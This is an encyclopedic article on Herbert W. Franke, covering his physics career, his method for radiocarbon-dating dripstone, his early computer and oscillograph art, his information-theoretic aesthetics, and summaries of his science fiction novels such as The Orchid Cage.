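# Herbert W. Franke (1927–2022): physicist, writer and computer artist

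## Who was Herbert W. Franke, and how did a physicist become a freelance writer?

Herbert W. Franke (14 May 1927 – 16 July 2022) was an Austrian physicist who earned his living as a writer and made art with machines. He grew up in Vienna and spent most of his working life in Bavaria. SF Encyclopedia's *Franke, Herbert W* ranks him among the first contemporary German science fiction writers to stand comparison with authors in English. Historians of digital art know him for pictures he made from the 1950s on with cameras, X-ray machines and early computers, and cave researchers know him for a 1951 proposal for dating dripstone, the mineral that forms stalactites and stalagmites. These groups overlapped so little that Franke (1978), in *About Myself*, described keeping three CVs in his desk, one for each audience.

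### Vienna, the war and a doctorate

Most of what is known about Franke's childhood comes from his own recollections in very old age. In *Herbert W. Franke with Charlotte Kent* (Kent, 2022), he said that his father, an electrical engineer who later became a dean at Vienna's Technical University, gave him a box camera when he was nine or ten and soon afterwards let him do chemistry experiments at the kitchen table once a week. His father assumed he would become an electrical engineer too.

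Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, when Franke was ten. He was already a heavy reader of what Germans then called future novels. When he had read all the ones in the library, he pestered the librarian, who brought him forbidden books from a hidden store. These were by Franz Kafka, Gustav Meyrink and Leo Perutz, all writers of the fantastic with roots in Prague. Franke liked the wonder in them, but it bothered him that the stories gave no logical explanation for what happened. He wanted stories that were both fantastic and scientific.

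As a teenager, Franke did labour service and then military service. The literary scholar Hans Esselborn, writing in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2023*, a German yearbook, traces the dictatorships in Franke's fiction to this experience of the last phase of the Third Reich. Franke made a similar link, telling Meier in *Technology Is Not a Threat to Art* that he had lived under mass surveillance as a teenager and expected computers to perfect it. He said this about eighty years after the events, having written many novels on the subject, so hindsight may have made the link seem somewhat neater than it was.

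After the war, Franke enrolled in chemistry to understand the fundamentals of matter. He decided that the chemistry of the 1940s could not explain them and switched to physics fairly soon. He took his doctorate in 1950 with a dissertation on electron optics, the technique of steering beams of electrons with electric and magnetic fields, much as glass lenses steer light. Electron microscopes depend on this technique. Franke later described the field's main aim as making the invisible visible, and he liked to think that his other pursuits shared it.

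Physics at the University of Vienna belonged to the philosophical faculty, so physicists graduated as Dr. phil. and had to sit an oral examination in philosophy, the *Philosophicum*. Franke looked for a lecture course to help him prepare. He opened the door of the largest auditorium, where some 2,000 students were listening to a well-known philosopher, heard the words "the soul of the atom" and left. In a tiny room in an old part of the building, he found Victor Kraft lecturing on the theory of value.

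Kraft was one of the last members of the Vienna Circle still at the university. The Circle had brought philosophers, mathematicians and physicists together between the wars, and its members wanted philosophy to meet the standards of logic and science. Franke said in 1978 that Kraft's lectures matched his own idea of philosophy as something compatible with the findings of natural science. Paul Feyerabend, a fellow physics student who later became famous for attacking the idea of a single scientific method, also attended and often stood up to rebut Kraft. Franke named Ernst Mach, Ludwig Wittgenstein, Kurt Gödel and Karl Popper as his philosophical world, but he also told Kent that philosophy had been an obligation for Viennese physicists and not a hobby of his, so the Circle's influence on him is easy to overstate. He did keep a preference for people who tackled philosophical questions by analysis,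 and it resurfaced when he began to theorise about art.

The sources disagree about where in Vienna he studied. *Herbert W. Franke*, a page from ZKM, the art and media centre in Karlsruhe that holds his archive, includes two biographies. One says he studied at the Technical University (then the Technische Hochschule), and the other says he studied both there and at the University of Vienna. Franke's 1978 text mentions only the University. His Dr. phil. and philosophy examination suggest that he graduated from the University, though he may well have attended courses at the Technische Hochschule.

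### From the Siemens press office to the deckchair

After a short research job in Vienna, Franke moved to Bavaria and worked from 1952 to 1957 in the advertising and press department of the electrical company Siemens in Erlangen. *Biography*, from art meets science, the foundation named after him, states that he always worked as a freelancer after his doctorate, but the photograph it includes of him behind a desk at Siemens in 1952 is better evidence.

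None of these accounts explains why he left, but by then he had some proof that he could sell books. *Wildnis unter der Erde*, about his adventures in the caves of central Europe, came out in 1956 while he was still employed. *Kunst und Konstruktion*, on the aesthetic potential of scientific photography, followed in 1957, the year he went freelance.

By the foundation's count, about a third of Franke's nearly fifty books are popular non-fiction. In the 1960s he wrote on modern physics, plastics, chemistry, human descent and advertising techniques, which he knew from experience. The books varied in quality. The historian Ralf Bülow, who surveys them in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, calls *… nichts bleibt uns als das Staunen* (1959) one of Franke's weakest works and thinks readers were right to forget it. It has 24 chapters in 160 pages and few concrete details about rockets or computers,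 and its chapter on automated art copies from a book Franke had published two years earlier. Franke wrote *Die unbewältigte Zukunft* (1970) with Emil Heinz Graul, a specialist in nuclear medicine. Bülow rates this book much more highly, as a good introduction to scientific forecasting with a well-informed chapter on coming generations of computers.

That book came out just as public enthusiasm for technology was starting to fade. Bülow guesses that Franke felt the change and moved his forecasting into science fiction. Franke had been publishing science fiction books since 1960, but the guess fits what he wrote in 1978, that far more people read novels about the future than non-fiction, and that few can picture what a five-metre change in sea level means until they read about it in a story.

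Franke also defended simplification in popular science. Many experts objected to simplified accounts and to pictures of atoms as little balls. He answered that nobody can take in unlimited complexity at once, so everyone, experts included, moves from simple mental models to more complicated ones. He relied on a rule from the German mathematician and educator Helmar Frank that a coarse model is permissible as long as it can be refined step by step.

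Franke told Meier that he made his living from writing and that he sent magazines and publishers proposals for articles and books, always more than they would accept. Lecture tours also brought in money, especially early on. He edited science fiction series for German publishers through the 1960s and 1970s as well.

Franke switched from typing to dictation to produce enough text, because he could speak much faster than he could type. At the time he was living with a film producer who had contacts at the nearby Bavaria film studios, where experienced secretaries were glad of extra work in the evenings. He dictated letters to them on tape at first and, by the early 1960s, novels. He wrote the novels in the summer, lying on a deckchair in the garden or, in bad weather, in his cactus house, and spoke every comma and full stop aloud. He managed about ten manuscript pages a day. At that rate he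 would have produced some 300 pages a month, which is consistent with his claim to have finished a novel in a few weeks.

His widow, Susanne Päch, who met him in 1979, describes the same routine in art meets science's *The story teller*. He started from a page of keywords and character names but kept adding characters as he dictated. Once he forgot a name and used a placeholder, which somebody had to correct by hand over several pages. Retyping cost money, and he had little, so the first draft was usually the last. Päch says this was also a matter of principle, because Franke regarded language as a means of conveying the model behind a story and had no wish to polish it. Both explanations are probably true, and they help explain why his prose can seem plain.

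### Dating dripstone

Franke began caving as a student, when Austrians could hardly travel abroad and there was unexplored territory beneath the Alps. He continued for decades. His longest expedition, at about the time of the first moon landing, lasted fourteen days in the cave system of the Dachstein massif. He remarked that his party was more cut off than the astronauts, who had radio contact. He also applied physics to cave research, which led to a lasting scientific result.

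In 1949 the American chemist Willard Libby and his colleagues had shown how to date organic remains with radiocarbon, or carbon-14. Cosmic rays produce this radioactive form of carbon from nitrogen in the air. Plants take it in and animals eat the plants, so living things hold about the same proportion of it as the air. When an organism dies, it stops taking in carbon-14, and the amount it holds halves about every 5,700 years, so the share that remains shows how long ago it died.

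Stone seems a hopeless candidate for this method. Franke, in *Altersbestimmungen an Sinter mit radioaktivem Kohlenstoff*, a three-page article of 1951 in the Austrian caving journal *Die Höhle*, argued that dripstone is an exception because of how it forms. Rainwater picks up carbon dioxide and seeps through limestone, where it dissolves some of the rock:

CaCO₃ + CO₂ + H₂O → Ca(HCO₃)₂

One of the two carbon atoms on the right comes from the carbon dioxide, which contains radiocarbon in the normal proportion. The other comes from limestone so old that its radiocarbon has decayed. When the water drips into a cave, the reaction reverses and solid calcium carbonate crystallises out. Half the carbon escapes as gas, but the two kinds of atom behave almost identically in the reaction, so the stone keeps the same mixture as the water. Franke concluded that fresh dripstone starts with about half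 the radiocarbon of the air, and that its age can be calculated from how much remains. He expected the method to have a practical range of 15,000 years for the time being, with an error of 5 to 10 per cent. He regretted that nobody could yet try it, because the measurements needed precision apparatus and a lot of time.

He made the same proposal that year in the journal *Naturwissenschaften*. The foundation art meets science says it met great scepticism, but not from whom. There were two good reasons for doubt, and Franke discussed both with Karl Otto Münnich and John Vogel, physicists at the University of Heidelberg.

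One problem was the starting value of carbon-14. Franke, Münnich and Vogel (1958) explained in *Auflösung und Abscheidung von Kalk* that it could lie anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent of the level in living matter, because water needs surplus carbon dioxide to hold dissolved lime and exchanges carbon with the gas from roots and microbes as it passes through the soil. That range leaves an uncertainty of one half-life. Measurements of hard water fell between 70 and 85 per cent, which cut the uncertainty to roughly 1,500 years. Researchers could narrow it further by measuring the water in the cave and assuming that it had not changed much. Someone who wanted only the difference in age between two layers could ignore the problem.

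The other worry was that dripstone might keep exchanging carbon with passing water long after it formed, which would make it look too young. The Heidelberg group tested a more vulnerable material, fine-grained lime from old soil layers in constant contact with water rich in radiocarbon. Very little radiocarbon had entered the lime, so solid dripstone should be little affected.

The first cave results appeared a year later in *Erste Ergebnisse von Kohlenstoff-Isotopenmessungen an Kalksinter* (Franke, Münnich and Vogel, 1959), which covered samples from several sites, including the Doktorshöhle, a cave in northern Bavaria. The outside of one stalagmite there held 82 per cent of the standard radiocarbon content, which made it practically modern. The inside held 56 per cent, which gave an age of about 3,300 years. A thick crystalline layer in the same cave contained no detectable radiocarbon,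 so it had to be more than 30,000 years old. The paper also corrected Franke's 1951 assumption that the carbon dioxide came straight from the air, which contains too little of it to dissolve much rock. Nearly all of it comes from living soil, so a large mass of dripstone is evidence that plants once grew overhead.

A worked example shows how much the starting value matters. Take a piece of dripstone with 25 per cent of the radiocarbon in modern living matter, and use today's figure of 5,730 years for the half-life. The rule is

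age = half-life × log₂(starting share ÷ measured share)

If the stone had started at 100 per cent, it would have gone through two half-lives and be 11,460 years old. If 15 per cent of its original carbon had come from old limestone, it would have started at 85 per cent and be about 10,100 years old. On Franke's first assumption of 50 per cent, it would be only 5,730 years old. These figures leave out changes in the air's radiocarbon over time, for which laboratories now make a separate correction. Starting from 85 instead of 100 per cent always reduces the calculated age by about 1,340 years, a serious error for a young stalagmite but a small one for a very old one.

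The figure of 85 per cent comes from Franke's later work with Mebus Geyh, a geochronologist in Hannover. Franke and Geyh (1970), in *Isotopenphysikalische Analysenergebnisse von Kalksinter*, derived it for the period since the last ice age by comparing many dates from dripstone with dates from organic material. They put the remaining uncertainty at about 1,000 years either way. Their best evidence was a stalagmite whose growth time, measured by radiocarbon, agreed with a count of its annual layers. They also reported that radiocarbon gave an age of 10,000 years for a stalactite in the Charlottenhöhle, in southern Germany, that had formed on an electric cable about 80 years old. They attributed the error to an unusual soil above the cave that gave off ancient carbon dioxide, and found no such conditions for 78 other stalagmites.

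The dates also provided evidence about past climate. Franke and Geyh found almost no dripstone in central Europe from 20,000 to 13,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, while in southern Europe it kept forming. Franke co-authored nearly all these tests, so they are not independent confirmation, but the Heidelberg and Hannover laboratories had no obvious stake in his being right.

In October 2025 the University of Innsbruck opened a dating laboratory named after Franke. The university's *New lab opened* credits him as the first to propose, in 1951, that radiometric methods could date cave deposits. *The Herbert W. Franke Lab* (2025), a press release from the foundation art meets science, says only that he was one of the first scientists to study the question. The foundation is helping to fund the laboratory's running costs for ten years, which is relevant when weighing the tribute,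 but the date of the 1951 article is not in dispute. The laboratory uses a different method from his. It measures uranium and thorium, which takes dating back about half a million years, according to the university's *New laboratory provides precise insights into past environmental conditions*. Old carbon from the limestone does not affect this technique, because it relies on the slow decay of uranium into thorium inside the stone.

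### Cybernetics and two kinds of computer

In the 1978 text Franke called himself a scientist and a cybernetician, and he put that above the three occupations on his CVs. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, above all through feedback. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s. A thermostat is the standard example of feedback. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and then measures the result. Cyberneticians thought the same description would fit a hand reaching for a cup or a government adjusting taxes. Cybernetics appealed to Franke because one set of concepts might cover physics, perception and art, and the same concepts could describe a state that steers its citizens.

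Franke worked with both analog and digital computers. An analog computer calculates with continuously varying quantities, usually voltages. It adds two numbers by combining two voltages, and produces a wave by making a voltage rise and fall. The answer appears at once as a curve on a screen, but it is only as exact as the components, and a new problem generally requires new wiring. A digital computer represents everything as digits and follows a list of instructions one step at a time. It can repeat a calculation exactly and take on a different task when given a different program. Franke started with an analog machine that a friend built for him in the 1950s, and didn't get access to digital ones until the 1960s.

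## How did he make art with machines, and what was his cybernetic aesthetics?

Franke came to art through scientific photographs. While working on his dissertation in electron optics, he noticed that some microscope pictures were beautiful, although nobody had taken them for their beauty. He told Meier he suspected that physics and nature shared principles of order that had an aesthetic effect, and he started making pictures himself to find out. He also had a practical reason for using machines. In 1978 he called himself a little lazy and impatient, and said that putting things on paper by hand disgusted him because it was so slow.

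### Light, wire and X-rays

Franke began the experiments in 1952 in the photo laboratory at Siemens, where he worked, with help from a photography apprentice, Andreas Hübner. For the series *Lichtformen* (Forms of Light), they painted wires white, lit them and moved them in front of a camera with its shutter open. The film recorded every position of the wire in a single image, which showed what looked like a curved, translucent body.

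For another series, Franke laid one transparent film of parallel lines over another. Two sets of lines that nearly match produce a moiré, a much coarser pattern. If the lines are 1 mm apart on one film and 1.1 mm apart on the other, broad bands appear every 11 mm. Franke lifted and bent the upper film until the bands curved.

This is generative photography, which creates forms from light by a set procedure and does not depict objects. Foundation Herbert W. Franke's (art meets science) *Historical Press Release to the Exhibition*, a 1959 text, traces this branch of abstract photography to László Moholy-Nagy and Man Ray. The foundation's *From Lightforms to Oscillograms* credits Franke and a few others with a more systematic approach. That seems fair, since he worked through one physical effect at a time. A more recent model was the German photographer Peter Keetman, who had made figures with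 a vibrating rod. Franke acknowledged the debt in his first art book, and the foundation has published translated passages from it as Franke's *"Art and Construction" from 1957*.

From 1954 he also used X-ray machines. He used soft rays, the kind doctors used on skin, to look inside fruit and flowers, and hard rays, normally used to test materials, to photograph a typewriter, a cigarette case and an egg cup. These pictures depict objects, so they fit the definition of generative photography rather badly. They have more in common with his caving, which he valued because it showed a world that people on the surface never see.

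### Curves on a five-centimetre screen

Franz Raimann, a physicist and friend from Franke's student days in Vienna, built the analog computer. It could add, subtract, multiply, divide, differentiate and integrate. Franke set the values on a control board, and the result appeared on a cathode-ray oscillograph, an instrument in which voltages steer a beam of electrons across a glowing screen. One voltage moves the beam sideways and another moves it up and down. Two plain waves are enough for a drawing:

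x = sin(at), y = sin(bt)

If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, the oscilloscope beam traces a figure of eight. Ratios such as 3 to 4 give a denser pattern of loops. Franke superimposed waves and changed them while he watched the image, which digital computers of the 1960s rarely allowed.

Franke used an oscillograph that belonged to an electronics hobbyist. Its screen was five centimetres across, and the beam would not focus sharply. He took advantage of this defect by moving the camera past the screen with the shutter open, so that each line fanned out into a band of fine parallel lines. He called the pictures *Oszillogramme*.

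Accounts date the first of them from 1954 to 1956. Foundation Herbert W. Franke's *Art Historical Classification* gives December 1955. In an undated Madrid lecture, which survives in Spanish as *Estetica Cibernetica*, Franke said he had worked this way since 1956. He also named the American Ben Laposky, who took up the subject in 1952, as the first to do so. Franke wrote in 1957 that he had not known Laposky's work when he began his own experiments.

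On 3 January 1959 the Museum of Applied Arts in Vienna opened *Experimental Aesthetics*, an exhibition of Franke's photographs and oscillograms. The foundation calls it the first in Europe to show pictures from electronic computing systems and, in *Experimental Aesthetics 1959*, the "silent big bang of computer art". The foundation also says the show travelled to Zurich, London and Munich. eMuseum.ch, a Swiss online collection catalogue, gives some support for the Zurich stop, listing a 1959 exhibition of the same title at the city's Kunstgewerbemuseum.

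In *Information Aesthetics*, Nake (2012), a computer scientist and one of the first digital artists, dates the start of computer art later, to 5 February 1965, when Georg Nees showed a dozen or so drawings in Stuttgart. The two claims are compatible if Nake's concerns digital pictures only, and Franke himself called Nees's exhibition the first of digital graphics. Franke defined computer art as art made with the help of algorithmic programs. This does not quite settle whether the oscillograms count, because an analog machine follows no list of instructions.

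Around 1959 Franke used a large, sharp screen for the film *Dance of the Electrons*. A television company wanted the electronic music replaced, but the producer Rolf Engler refused, and the film never reached the public. The art world paid little attention to Franke's work, but the art historian Franz Roh told him to take it seriously. Franke started calling it art in the 1950s, when many other pioneers preferred to call theirs design.

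### Squares, a film and Einstein

Franke had to persuade large laboratories to let him use their digital computers. He told Tepe (2020), in *Border-crosser between Science and Art*, that the Max Planck Institute for Psychiatry let him use its mainframe for *Quadrate* (Squares) in 1967. In the interview with Kent he dated the series 1969–70, so he may have returned to it. The program set the rules of the picture, and a random generator determined the arrangement of the red, yellow and orange elements. Because Franke knew the probabilities, he could calculate how complex each picture was. He showed a screen print from the series at the 1970 Venice Biennale. When Meier pressed him to choose his most important work, he picked *Squares* because it had let him study art with the exact methods of a natural scientist.

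In 1973 he made *Digital Einstein*, a series of portraits, on a Siemens image-processing system designed for medicine. Representational portraits were a departure for him. He told Kent that constructing a representational picture in three dimensions would have made no sense on early computers, but an image processor can alter an existing picture. Around the same time he made the computer film *Rotations/Projections* on a system engineers used to lay out microchip layers. Scenes from it ran behind dancers at the Bavarian State Opera in 1974.

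Some pioneers had a mainframe they could rely on through their jobs, but Franke never did. He thought this was possibly an advantage because it kept him looking for new machines. It also helps explain why his pictures vary so much from series to series.

### The three art books

*Kunst und Konstruktion* (1957) is Franke's book about the photographic experiments. In it he argued that technology opened up territory artists had not reached and was no enemy of art. He thought his abstract figures were beautiful because they depict relations between physical quantities, and continuous functions describe these relations. By continuity he meant curves without breaks, kinks or sudden changes of curvature, which is stricter than the mathematical term. For nature's discontinuous processes, he looked to statistics as a higher kind of order. He also advised that the more elements a picture has, the simpler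 they should be, or viewers will find it chaotic.

In the book, Franke also urged people not to judge a picture by how it was made, a plea he repeated in various forms for 65 years. He objected to calling a picture art if it was described as painted intuitively, but not if the label included mathematics. Calculation, he wrote, only moved the creative work to another level, from vague volition to clear intention.

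In *Phänomen Kunst* (1967) he turned from the properties of curves to the people looking at them, and first published his rational model of art. He argued that art gives satisfaction because it suits the senses and the brain unusually well, with a good balance between novelty and repetition. Repetition also makes a style recognisable. Viewers notice different amounts of repetition depending on what they already know, so the balance cannot be the same for everyone.

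*Computergraphik – Computerkunst* (1971), a survey, is probably the most influential of the three. History of Information's *Franke Issues the First Comprehensive Treatise on Computer Graphics* notes that Gustav Metzger translated it into English within the year. The book covers music, film and poetry as well as pictures, because Franke saw the computer as the first machine that could serve every art. He placed computer art in the tradition of Constructivism, the abstract art of geometric forms, and thought computer art was part of a wider trend towards rational analysis.

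The publisher De Gruyter Brill listed bilingual editions of the first and third books, *Kunst und Konstruktion / Art and Construction* (2026) and *Computergrafik* (2026), for the first half of 2026, but both are late. Foundation Herbert W. Franke's *Finally in English* now gives October 2027 for both and an expected date of 2028 for *Phänomen Kunst*.

### Art as an offer to perception

Franke wanted one theory that would cover a sonata, a poem and a print. The only common feature he could find was that they all reach people through the senses. So he treated every work as an offer to perception, and concluded that whatever limits perception must also limit art.

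To make this exact he needed a unit. The American mathematician Claude Shannon had supplied one with his measure of information, which has to do with surprise and not with meaning. If a source picks signs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per sign is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. A fair coin yields one bit per toss, and a coin with two heads yields none. Franke, in *Cybernetic Art Model*, a text from the 1970s, described the complexity of a message as the length in bits of its shortest possible coding.

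The senses take in a great deal, but the brain filters most of it out or handles it unconsciously. According to Franke, a person can consciously absorb about 16 bits a second and hold about 160 bits in mind, or ten seconds' worth. Below that rate, people get bored and look for something else. Above it, they become irritated, concentrate harder and, if that fails, give up. Near it, they are interested and find the experience pleasant. The theory is cybernetic because it describes a feedback loop in which an artist designs a stream of information to match this rate, watches how the public responds and adjusts the next work.

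Franke used the same two figures in Madrid and credited the approach to Helmar Frank's information psychology. Both are upper limits that he took from psychological tests. Any such figure depends on how many alternatives the tester assumes a person is choosing between, so 16 is better read as a rough magnitude than a constant.

If each cell in a 10 by 10 grid is randomly black or white, the grid holds 100 bits, one per cell, and takes a little over six seconds to absorb. If the right half mirrors the left, only 50 cells can vary, so the grid holds 50 bits and takes about three seconds. Both versions fit within the 160 bits. A random 20 by 20 grid holds 400 bits, which is too many. One mirror axis reduces this to 200 bits, which is still too many, and a second axis, as in a simple kaleidoscope, reduces it to 100. On this account, symmetry is attractive because it lets people grasp a larger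 pattern than they otherwise could.

Someone who has absorbed all 100 bits of the grid should find the picture dull from then on, yet people return to the same paintings for decades. Franke explained this with the multi-level model. People can choose which level of a work to attend to, and in Madrid he named three: the arrangement of the signs, what they stand for, and an allegorical meaning behind that. If the artist keeps each level near the optimal rate, viewers can start again at the next level and notice things they missed the first time. He thought artists had always done this by intuition and that his theory could give them a grammar for it.

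He also concluded from the theory that art is useful to society. Perceiving art is a form of learning, so it exercises the ability to see connections. People once needed this ability to survive in the wild, and they still need it in complicated societies.

### What he took from others

Franke acknowledged that he had taken most of the parts of his cybernetic aesthetics from others. Max Bense, a philosopher in Stuttgart, had brought Shannon's concept of information into aesthetics in the 1950s. Bense built on a formula by the American mathematician George Birkhoff, in which aesthetic measure equals order divided by complexity. He looked for this value in the object itself, independently of any observer. Franke adopted the use of information but rejected the idea that a work's aesthetic value is independent of the viewer, because viewers know different things and therefore perceive different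 amounts of novelty.

He was closer to Abraham Moles, a physicist and psychologist in Strasbourg, who expected people to rate works highest when they fell between the banal and the chaotic. Moles multiplied order by complexity instead of dividing, as Birkhoff had, and Nake reports that experiments favoured multiplication. The grid shows why. Let complexity be its information H, out of a maximum of 100 bits, and let order be the unused share, 1 − H/100. Division gives ever higher scores as H approaches zero, so a nearly blank sheet scores highest. Multiplication gives H(1 − H/100), which is zero for a blank sheet and for pure noise, and highest at 50 bits, the value of the mirrored grid.

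Franke credited the communications engineer Karl Steinbuch with a cybernetic approach and with strong encouragement in the 1960s. The psychology came from Frank, who described how people group signs into larger "supersigns", as readers group letters into words, until the information fits into short-term memory. Frank also calculated how often a sign should appear to make the most impression. Rarer signs are more surprising but contribute less to the whole, so the calculation multiplies a sign's frequency, p, by its surprise, −log p. The product is largest at p = 1/e, or about 37 per cent, so a designer who wanted the black cells to stand out in the grid would make 37 of the 100 cells black.

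Franke's own contribution was mainly to combine these parts, add the multi-level model and make pictures to test the result. He taught the theory at the University of Munich from 1973. He told Tepe that this post ended in 1997, but other sources give 1998. Somebody may have confused it with his post at the Munich Academy of Fine Arts, where he taught from 1984 to 1998. He also taught at Bielefeld.

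### The missing hand and the missing meaning

Traditional artists and critics complained that Franke's works did not show enough of his own hand. Franke replied to Kent that every machine has its own creative potential and that he had never sought a personal style. He said his signature was in the underlying code. Nees had met a similar objection in Stuttgart in 1965, when a professor of painting asked whether the machine could paint in the professor's manner. Nees said it could, if the professor told him how he painted. Nees's reply is a good answer to people who think style can't be analyzed, but it doesn't answer people who value a drawing because a particular person drew it.

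Nake's criticism is harder to answer because he had tested the theory. In Toronto in the late 1960s, he wrote a program that treated all the aesthetic measures he knew as requirements and searched for a picture that met them. It produced a probability distribution, which fits an infinite number of pictures. He needed a second program to arrange the colours, and by the end he had stopped believing in numerical aesthetics. Nake argues that Shannon's formula describes a source that keeps sending messages and doesn't account for form, symmetry or which signs are next to each other.

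The 10 by 10 grid supports him. A chequerboard has 50 black cells, and a random scatter or a crude portrait can have 50 too. Counting only frequencies gives 100 bits for all three. Franke's definition by shortest coding is better, since one sentence is enough to describe a chequerboard, but no general procedure can find the shortest coding of every picture. This problem affects his own test material. In the series *Drakula* (1971–72) he used dragon curves, lines that turn left or right at regular intervals, and counted one bit per turn. That count is right only if the turns are unpredictable, but the classic dragon curve follows a short folding rule.

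Some of Nake's objections apply more to Bense than to Franke. Nake notes that Franke stopped studying the object in isolation and looked instead at how viewers adapt their perception to the flow of signs. The multi-level model also has room for meaning, but Franke's figures apply to turns, colours and cells, and he offered no comparable way to count the bits in an allegory. The theory works best for abstract pictures, which the foundation says he started with.

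Franke defended his claims as concrete enough to test. He described such tests in Madrid and in the 1970s text, but gave no results in either. Nake says that the few empirical studies in the wider movement produced no convincing results. In *Overcoming Information Aesthetics*, Hernández-Ramírez (2016) attributes the approach's lack of popularity among art scholars to its mostly quantitative nature.

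In its account of Franke's leading ideas, the Foundation Herbert W. Franke says that the study of perception has passed from psychology to brain research, but not whether brain research has confirmed his theory. Elsewhere it says that information psychology later confirmed his principle of balancing order and disorder. This is weak support, because information psychology was the school of his collaborator Frank and a source of the theory.

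Later work shares his general outlook. Leder and Nadal (2014), in *Ten years of a model of aesthetic appreciation and aesthetic judgments*, also treat aesthetic experience as information processing, and *Combining universal beauty and cultural context in a unifying model* (2015) separates the perception of form from the effect of context. Neither model tests a 16-bit optimum. Brain research has made it respectable to study art as perception, which Franke was doing by the 1960s, but this does not confirm his numbers.

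### Can a machine be an artist?

In an interview with Kent a few months before his death in 2022, Franke said he had tried all his life to see machines as partners and not only as tools. He also said that a machine can become an artist. He wanted to see how far AI could go in generating new art, and had no interest in AI that copied or mixed the styles of old masters.

The answer follows fairly easily from his theory that a work becomes art through what happens in the person perceiving it, which means its maker needs neither a hand nor an inner life. But in the 1970s text he also described works of art as streams of information that somebody designs on purpose, and in his own practice he supplied the purpose. He did not tell Kent whether a machine would need a purpose of its own.

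## What do his novels say about computers that govern people?

Franke started his first novel, an adventure story about a lake of strange matter, at about fifteen. He wrote his first real science fiction as a student, and the Viennese cultural magazine *Neue Wege* (New Ways) printed some of the stories in the early 1950s. According to Esselborn's obituary in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, these stories and his scientific training led a Munich publisher to ask him to edit a new series of novels about the future, including translations of well-known American ones. Esselborn says the publisher was Kindler, but Goldmann published Franke's own book in the series, *Der grüne Komet* (The Green Comet, 1960). The series was one volume short, so he filled the gap with this collection of very short stories, 64 by his count. As an editor, he was particularly interested in writers from Eastern Europe.

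Franke published twenty novels in three periods. Seven appeared between 1961 and 1970, nearly all at Goldmann. Nine followed at Suhrkamp between 1976 and 1990, when its *Phantastische Bibliothek* series brought German science fiction wider recognition. Interest fell in the 1990s, Suhrkamp closed the series, and he published no more novels until 2004, when dtv published the first of four. He also wrote about twenty radio plays, broadcast between 1964 and 1999, from the six plays of *Stimmen aus dem All* (Voices from Space) to *Die Rakete* (The Rocket).

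Esselborn writes in *The Beginning of German Post-War Science Fiction* that computers play a role in practically all of Franke's texts.

### *The Orchid Cage*

*Der Orchideenkäfig* (The Orchid Cage, 1961) is set around the year 112,000. Campoamor Stursberg explains in *Entre dos bloques ideológicos*, a Spanish survey of the fiction, that people on Earth by then live for sensations and science has become a pastime. The search for alien civilisations is a sport in which teams race each other.

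Two teams arrive at a ruined city on a distant planet. The story follows Don, an overbearing leader, Al, a cautious scientist, and Katia, who was matched with Don by a DNA test. The city has an outer ring of advanced machinery, an inner town that looks medieval, and a hidden centre. Explosives, moving statues and flying debris block their way. The explorers die, sometimes killing one another, but soon return.

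Franke reveals only gradually that the players never left Earth. Their equipment builds artificial bodies on the other planet and passes sensations back and forth. Each of the three parts ends with the loss of these bodies, which the equipment then rebuilds. The foundation's page *"The Orchid Cage" at Springer* compares this form of travel to quantum entanglement, but entangled particles cannot carry a message by themselves, so the physics is best taken as a plot device.

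The medieval town turns out to be a projection that hides a control centre. The visitors get some of the old machines running and learn from the archives that the builders looked human. Don thinks the builders wiped themselves out, as advanced species do, and that Earth stopped its own atomic and bacteriological wars just in time.

He is wrong. The city's machines have improved themselves until they became intelligent. They put the visitors on trial for the damage they have done and sentence them to death, but this hardly troubles the visitors because they are there only as duplicates. The visitors then learn that the builders are still alive, lying motionless while threads feed them calm, contentment and happiness. A visitor asks whether they think. In the dialogue that BookBeat's *Der Orchideenkäfig* reproduces, the answer is that they have no reason to, because happiness comes only through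 feeling and everything else disturbs it. The title refers to these creatures, whom the machines tend like flowers.

The players on Earth have changed in the same way, though less. They too depend on a machine for their sensations, but they still quarrel, take risks and get curious. The publisher describes the book as a parable of human evolution in the age of technical communication, which seems right.

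In his epilogue to the English translation, which Springer published in 2024, Esselborn traces the danger to a flaw in automation itself. The machines left the visitors alone at first because they had no data showing that these people were dangerous, and their program provided for no action on the surface. They learn only from past events, so they can change the program only after something has happened. Esselborn concludes that a changing world calls for imagination, which the machines lack.

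This explains the slow response to the intruders better than it explains the ending. Esselborn also notes that the society had developed its machines to fulfil wishes. By that standard the machines did well, since their builders are safe and happy. A machine with perfect foresight might have put the builders in the same condition sooner. The problem is the goal, and faster learning would not have corrected it.

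García (2022), in *Modos de la distopía y representaciones de la técnica*, looks at the explorers instead and reads the book as a critique of instrumental reason, which is reasoning about how to reach an end or control a thing without considering whether the end is worth having. The explorers measure and test whatever they find, demand a logical explanation for it, and see a new device chiefly as something to operate. The idea that the machinery might be running for no purpose disturbs them most. García considers this obsession pathological.

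One member of the expedition, Rene, responds to machines the way other people respond to music, and sees a machine that sets its own program as the highest form of art for art's sake. García treats him as an eccentric who does not represent the book's outlook. García may be right, but Franke had been making art with machines for years and probably did not find Rene's feeling strange.

García also compares the book with Ernst Jünger's novel *The Glass Bees* (1957), about an industrialist who builds wonderful automata. Jünger softens his criticism of technology with nostalgia for country life and awe at the automata, whereas Franke offers no such consolation. García is less convincing in calling *The Orchid Cage* a fantasy of atomic terror in which machines outlive a vanished species. The species that built the machines still exists, and Don's theory that it destroyed itself is wrong. The builders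 came to their final state through comfort, which is a more awkward ending for Franke's readers.

### Watching people and looking after them

Esselborn sees as one of Franke's main achievements his development of a softer method of control, in which a government supplies so much comfort and amusement that few people want to disobey. This is closer to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* than to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the government keeps order by watching its citizens and punishing those who disobey. Esselborn connects Franke's interest in the softer method with the prosperity after the war, when Franke watched West Germany become a consumer society.

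Surveillance is most extreme in *Das Gedankennetz* (The Mind Net, 1961), in which a panel of lawyers and psychiatrists judges the loyalty of a man called Eric Frost. They use a system that creates artificial worlds in his brain, records how he behaves in them and compares this with the behaviour the state requires. He fails, and the penalty is surgery to make him loyal. Frost escapes into the sewers with an assistant from the clinic, but the escape is another artificial world, this time created to test her. The procedure is feedback of the kind cyberneticians studied, in which the state compares a citizen's behaviour with a target and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

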